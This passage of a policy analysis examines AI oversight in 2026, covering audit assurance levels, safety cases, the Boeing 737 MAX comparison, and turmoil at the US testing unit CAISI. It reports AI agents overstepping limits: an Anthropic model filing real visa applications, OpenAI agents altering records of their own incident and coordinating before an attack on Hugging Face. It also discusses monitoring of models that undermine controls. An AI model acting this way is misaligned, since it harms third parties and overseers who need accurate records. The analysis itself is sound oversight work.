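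OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under the accord, but they do so only in part. The accord's third step is about whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. METR's planned second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring would address this most directly, but METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement and had not settled the assessment's scope. Apollo will also examine whether OpenAI could detect a model that was reasoning about how to undermine its controls.

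The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The state laws already require some of them, including yearly audits in Illinois from 2028. Until more of the steps become law, a signatory that skips one probably risks little more than its reputation.

### Assurance levels and safety cases

A company can call either a six-week visit or a permanent team an independent assessment, so readers need a way to compare them. The main academic proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, came from Miles Brundage's AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. It had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The levels describe how much confidence an audit can give in a company's claims, so a dangerous model can have a high level if the audit was thorough.

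Level 1 resembles the better outside tests that developers already arrange. The audit is time-limited and relies heavily on what the company provides. At higher levels the auditor sees more confidential material and takes less on trust. Level 4 is continuous and should detect even deliberate deception by the company, so that rival countries could rely on it in a treaty. Brundage and his co-authors recommended level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced.

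On this scale, Transluce's pilot probably belongs near level 1, and METR's work at Anthropic may go further. The highest levels are still mostly a research goal, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Even with willing cooperation, the investigators had incomplete records and an unreliable AI system to help read them. The proposal also has a conflict of interest, because several co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if audits became compulsory.

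Some technical methods may make access easier to negotiate. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff describing tests in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But such tests don't help an investigator who needs to know what a manager did after reading an alarming result.

OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, OpenAI could claim that its models do not undermine their controls during internal use. Apollo's project divides this kind of claim into four parts: training did not reward such behaviour, strong tests could not provoke it, it had not occurred in internal use, and the company would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. An auditor can then challenge each part separately.

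In a safety case, the developer must show why a model is safe, whereas an ordinary system card may just report that testers found no serious danger. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But an author who sets out to prove that something is safe may stop looking for evidence that it isn't. After a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with a long record of safe flights must be safe. The review also criticised the independent adviser that had supported the document. A compulsory safety case for AI would therefore need a reader with the time to check it and the power to reject it.

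### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Amodei took the FAA as a model for AI oversight in June, three months before he promised embedded evaluators. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the FAA relies heavily on the manufacturers' own staff, and that arrangement contributed to two of the worst air disasters of recent years.

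The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to examine designs on its behalf and confirm that they meet its rules. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees. It paid them, and they worked alongside colleagues who were trying to finish the aircraft on time.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The pilot considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the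 FAA about it.

One of the committee's main themes was "conflicted representation", in which employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about safety problems and failed to pass them on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also learned in 2017 that a light meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, but it told the FAA and the airlines only after the first crash. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

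The Boeing case most resembles AI in how information is shared. People inside Boeing knew about a danger but did not tell the outsiders who needed to know. OpenAI's rules for Apollo could produce the same result, because unapproved employees can't discuss anything substantive with the evaluators unless OpenAI is involved. Like the airlines, Hugging Face depended on another company's knowledge of a fault that could harm it.

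Some of the other differences favour the AI evaluators. METR's staff work for METR, so a manager at Anthropic can't delay their promotion or cut their pay. They can also publish their disagreements, whereas Boeing's representatives reported through the company. Faculty is less protected, because Anthropic pays for its work and does other business with Faculty's parent company.

Aviation oversight is stronger in almost every other respect. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and it grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, whereas METR can't stop a model's release. The FAA tests against rules that engineers developed over decades, while AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure. A certified aircraft changes slowly, but a developer may train several new versions of a model during a four-month pilot program. Investigators have a legal right to the flight recorder after a crash, but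 OpenAI held the records of its own incident, which some of its agents had tried to alter.

After the crashes, Congress kept the system of company representatives but passed a law in December 2020 that required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf. The law also protected these employees' right to speak directly to FAA staff and penalised managers who interfere with their work. AI developers could give embedded evaluators similar protection by contract, but OpenAI still approves the evaluators' staff and decides which of its employees they can freely question.

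## April to December 2026: the contest in Washington over who tests models

CAISI takes no money from the developers whose models it tests, so it avoids one of the problems that METR and other outside evaluators face. Its problems in 2026 came from the federal government. Between April and November it went through two directors, lost permission to publish assessments of models and changed its name again, while White House officials, cabinet secretaries and companies argued over who should test models.

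Reporters learned much of this from anonymous sources. The table separates their accounts from what documents and official statements confirm.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Documents or official statements | Unnamed people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Chris Fall becomes director instead of Collin Burns | Commerce confirmed that it had chosen Fall | The White House forced Burns out |
| 5 May | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Text of the announcement | The White House ordered its removal |
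| 5 June | Memorandum on AI and national security | Full text, with no mention of CAISI | |
| June | Halt to publication | A senator's letter, based on press reports | The instruction itself, and who gave it |
| July | Fall resigns | Commerce confirmed it | He was only ever a temporary director |
| By 16 October | CAISI becomes CAISSI | New name on official guidance | |
| By November | Staff report informally to a White House office | | Two former officials described the request |

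### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He lasted four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk.

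Commerce gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department chose someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two accounts disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job, but neither suggests that anyone found fault with his work.

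A respectable argument against appointing Burns was that he would have judged the models of two former employers and their competitors. The institute had faced the same objection over Paul Christiano in 2024. But Commerce didn't give Mitchell that reason, and Burns could have stayed out of tests of his former employers' models.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reported that, according to an unnamed Commerce official, his appointment had always been temporary, and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director and was still filling in on 8 November, when the Associated Press examined the unit in an article ABC News published as *Staff at the US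 center for AI safety* (2026).

The unit also lost other experienced people. Christiano, its head of safety since 2024, stepped down in 2026 but stayed on as an adviser, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). An acting director who also has to run the rest of NIST has little time to fight the White House over a report, and a permanent successor may be reluctant to do so, knowing how short Burns's tenure was.

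### The agreements of May and the halt in June

Fall's main public achievement came on 5 May, when CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before and after release. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form, so CAISI had agreements with five of the leading American developers.

CAISI also described the TRAINS Taskforce, through which experts from other agencies advised on CAISI's tests and could take part in them. Security agencies could therefore join the testing a month before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Some officials later complained that the order had directed a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

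According to the same report, White House officials made CAISI take down the announcement while they finished the executive order. The removal can't have kept much secret, because NIST had also sent the news to subscribers in an email bulletin. There is no sign that the agreements lapsed, and CAISI kept testing models internally.

The instruction to stop publishing mattered more. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave it, and it was to last while the government implemented the executive order. No document containing the instruction has become public. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the administration was working closely together, but neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

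CAISI still released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Either the instruction never covered Chinese models or someone made exceptions. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press said CAISI was no longer publishing its research.

Some kind of pause was defensible in June because the NSA was about to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and public scores from a second agency might have contradicted it or revealed what it measured. But officials finished their testing framework in August, and the halt apparently continued for at least three more months. The halt also applied to subjects the NSA's benchmark doesn't cover, such as biology.

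One drawback is that the public hears alarming claims about AI without the government's evidence. In his lectures that autumn, Christiano argued that a group of AI models outside human control might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He was speaking for himself. His old unit has tested unreleased models, and its findings could help the public judge how plausible his claim is, but it can't publish them.

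### The memorandum that left CAISI out

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed it to fifteen officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the head of the government's personnel office, but not the Commerce Secretary. The text doesn't mention Commerce, NIST or CAISI.

The omission may look worse than it is, because the memorandum mainly concerns AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use themselves. In ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the campaign group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the memorandum's attention to technical staff and testing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center criticised it for other reasons, accusing Trump in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying lip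 service to civil liberties.

Two of the memorandum's instructions overlap with CAISI's work. In section 4(c), Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The partners might attack models together to find weaknesses, vet employees, protect data centres or prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. In section 5(f), he told the NSA and the intelligence director to produce standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The deadline for both was 3 October. Developers could end up working with two sets of government partners, and the government could have two sets of testing methods, one of them partly secret.

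In section 3, Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had made the institute the main contact for AI developers. This may be the provision that matters most to CAISI. CAISI kept the role because Lutnick had assigned it again in 2025, but after 5 June its authority came from a Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Neither is law, and either the secretary or the president could change CAISI's duties without anyone else's approval.

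### Who wanted what

Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had both pushed for security to count for more in model testing, and the executive order was a victory for both. Within two weeks they were at odds. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported, citing unnamed people, that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and Amazon had brought him its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. They were quarrelling over who should lead, and it was not obvious that a victory for either would have helped CAISI.

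CAISI is part of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, so he might have been its natural defender. His influence grew that June, but mainly because he had signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. In Axios's view, those controls amounted to a licensing system that might spread to other developers. Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. Commerce therefore gained power over releases just as its scientists lost the right to report on them. It is unclear whether Lutnick objected to the halt.

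David Sacks worried more about how much testing there would be than about which agency ran it. He had left his White House post for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued to argue for Sacks's views inside the White House and pressed Congress to override state AI laws.

In early June, OpenAI published proposals to give CAISI more money and responsibility. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that CAISI could run sophisticated tests and knew the leading companies. Companies rarely ask for more resources for the officials who inspect them, but OpenAI had several reasons to do so.

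Companies had several reasons to prefer CAISI. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. It also gave companies a single office to deal with and, unlike the NSA, had no hacking operations of its own. Companies probably had a commercial reason too, since CAISI can't delay a launch. Analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about national security officials judging a model risky and slowing its release.

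OpenAI had also asked California in 2025 to accept a testing agreement with CAISI as compliance with state law, and such an agreement is more useful to OpenAI if people respect CAISI. A company would praise a competent tester, but also one that can't harm the company. OpenAI's support is therefore only weak evidence that CAISI's tests are rigorous, and the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent are better evidence.

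Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a more patriotic argument. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, he welcomed the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI keep working alongside it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also wanted CAISI's research published "to the extent possible". He wrote that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. This argument supports publishing on Chinese models more strongly than on American ones. Still, Budd belonged to the president's own party, and he defended CAISI without opposing the security agencies.

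### The second new name and the October guidance

On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Trump signed an executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By the next day, NIST had changed the title of its main AI web page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

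Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. CAISSI's new name therefore suggests a narrower and stranger job than its actual one, which is mostly to test models that are on sale or about to be.

CAISSI could still publish advice. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, in issuing ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents misbehave during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. Unlike the computer system targeted in an ordinary cyber-attack, the AI system is the source of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident.

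Anthropic had just disclosed that a model submitted real visa applications after being asked to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. The practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

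The definition of a control incident excludes agent hijacking, the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in 2025, because the agencies count an action as instructed even if an attacker gave the instruction. A company might still have to treat a damaging hijacking as an ordinary security breach.

The agencies advise developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, to discard its machine after one use, and to let it reach only approved websites through a monitored gateway. They also tell developers to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. UK AISI lacked two of these precautions in July, when it left internet access open and had no live monitoring.

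CAISSI wrote this practical advice with agencies that had seemed likely to replace the unit. The White House evidently did not object to CAISSI publishing under its own name, but had stopped it from publishing findings about particular models. Those are also the publications most likely to embarrass a company or contradict an official.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

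Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the dispute with Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Kupor was previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helped fund the campaign against state AI laws. None of the four works for the Commerce Department. The vice president and the Treasury Secretary are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

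Politico obtained a copy of the charter, and three people familiar with the discussions confirmed it was genuine. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* summarises it in Croatian. The members must recommend ways for the government and companies to prepare for threats from AI, with particular attention to biological dangers and the water supply. Their report is to cover cyber security, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the consequences of regulating too much. Under the charter, developers bear ultimate responsibility for the risks. Wiles can extend the Force's life or transfer its work to another agency.

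According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the members adopted the charter at their first formal meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day clock, so their time runs out around 12 February 2027. They also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks, who has repeatedly warned against too much testing, sits on that council, and the charter lists him as an outside adviser to the Force. He can therefore influence both the study and the people who will read it.

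Before the meeting, the leaders responded to Anthropic's visa applications by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. They warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They probably could not enforce this. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter asks the Force to consider whether the law should require developers to notify the government of such incidents. A White House account of the meeting mentioned no new laws or rules.

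The Force put Michael in charge of designing a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The choice is awkward because he wrote the memorandum behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which the government was still defending in court in November. If Anthropic promptly reports a dangerous failure to him, it may be giving the government evidence against itself.

Aviation officials faced a similar problem. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake, but the warning had reached only that airline's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then asked all pilots to report near-misses. Many distrusted an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead and removing the names before sharing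 them. CAISSI can't punish anyone, so it would be a better recipient than the Pentagon for candid reports from AI developers.

Kupor has talked about going further than incident reports. In a 12 October interview, he said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check compliance and enforce it. That would add the public enforcement missing from the White House accord, but would also require officials who can tell a good audit from a bad one. CAISSI is the obvious place to find them.

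Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects rules to develop through talks with companies. He has pointed to how his old agency and the Federal Reserve manage risk. But Congress gave both bodies their powers by law, and companies talk to them knowing that they can impose penalties. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, objected that Congress had not authorised the Force. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would produce real protections or just publicity.

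### What Congress and its auditors can do

Congress could settle CAISSI's position by writing its duties into law. Committees in both houses approved bills to do this in 2024, but neither became law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who worked with Trahan on the draft, has called for making the unit a permanent part of NIST, as MeriTalk reported when Fall resigned. A permanent unit would be harder to abolish, but the White House could still tell it not to publish its findings. To prevent that, Congress would have to require publication, with exceptions for dangerous details, and specify who may withhold a report and for what reasons.

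Members of Congress can question officials and executives, who may decline to give useful answers. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the unit, three months after Congress began asking its own questions. After reports of how OpenAI's agents had worked together before the attack on Hugging Face, members also demanded urgent action to establish what had happened, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In early December, *AI #197* (thezvi) relayed reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Congress he did not know or recall most of what members asked him about.

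The FTC has more power over companies than CAISSI because it can order developers to hand over documents. But it is a poor check on the White House. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and its chairman now helps lead the president's task force. Developers that cooperate with the task force will therefore be dealing with the head of an agency that might have to sue them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better placed to examine the executive because it works for Congress. Its investigators sometimes go under cover. In 2007 they used a fake company to get a licence for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 28 days. They then altered the licence, and suppliers agreed to sell them a dangerous amount of material. The commission had rules for checking applicants, but the GAO showed that an applicant could get past them by lying.

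Covert testing suits AI safeguards well because an investigator can pose as an ordinary customer without the developer's permission, and the company has no chance to prepare. But it can't reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a few successful tricks don't show how often a safeguard fails. Investigators also have to keep their methods secret if publishing them would help criminals, so readers can't fully verify the results.

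### Whether closeness to the White House helps

The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could help the unit, partly because a weak office inside a large department seldom wins arguments about money. Its allocation is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A White House office could also make other agencies share secret information or release experts. If CAISSI's staff found something frightening in an unreleased model, they could reach the president's advisers within hours.

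Critics fear that officials would alter or suppress findings that displeased the AI industry. The informality makes this harder to detect, because a phone call suggesting that a finding needs more work may leave no record, whereas a formal order to change a report leaves a document that Congress can demand and that shows who gave the order. A scientist who has seen two directors leave in three months may comply after a single call.

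The White House's actions so far support the critics more than the optimists. According to press accounts, its officials removed a director, took down an announcement and stopped the unit's reports. By November, the unit still had no permanent director or larger budget. But those accounts rely heavily on people who disliked the changes, and the request to report informally was too recent to have brought in much money. The joint guidance of October modestly supports the optimists, since it suggests that the security agencies now work with CAISSI instead of bypassing it.

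Moving an institute closer to political leaders can bring it more money without restricting what it publishes. UK AISI moved closer to the prime minister in July 2026, received more money that October, and kept publishing the scores of named models. American officials could give CAISSI the same freedom to publish now, without moving it.

Congress also controls CAISSI's budget. Democrats will run both houses from January 2027 and could offer it more money if it publishes its assessments. Trump could veto the spending bill or withhold the assessments anyway, but he would have to do so openly.
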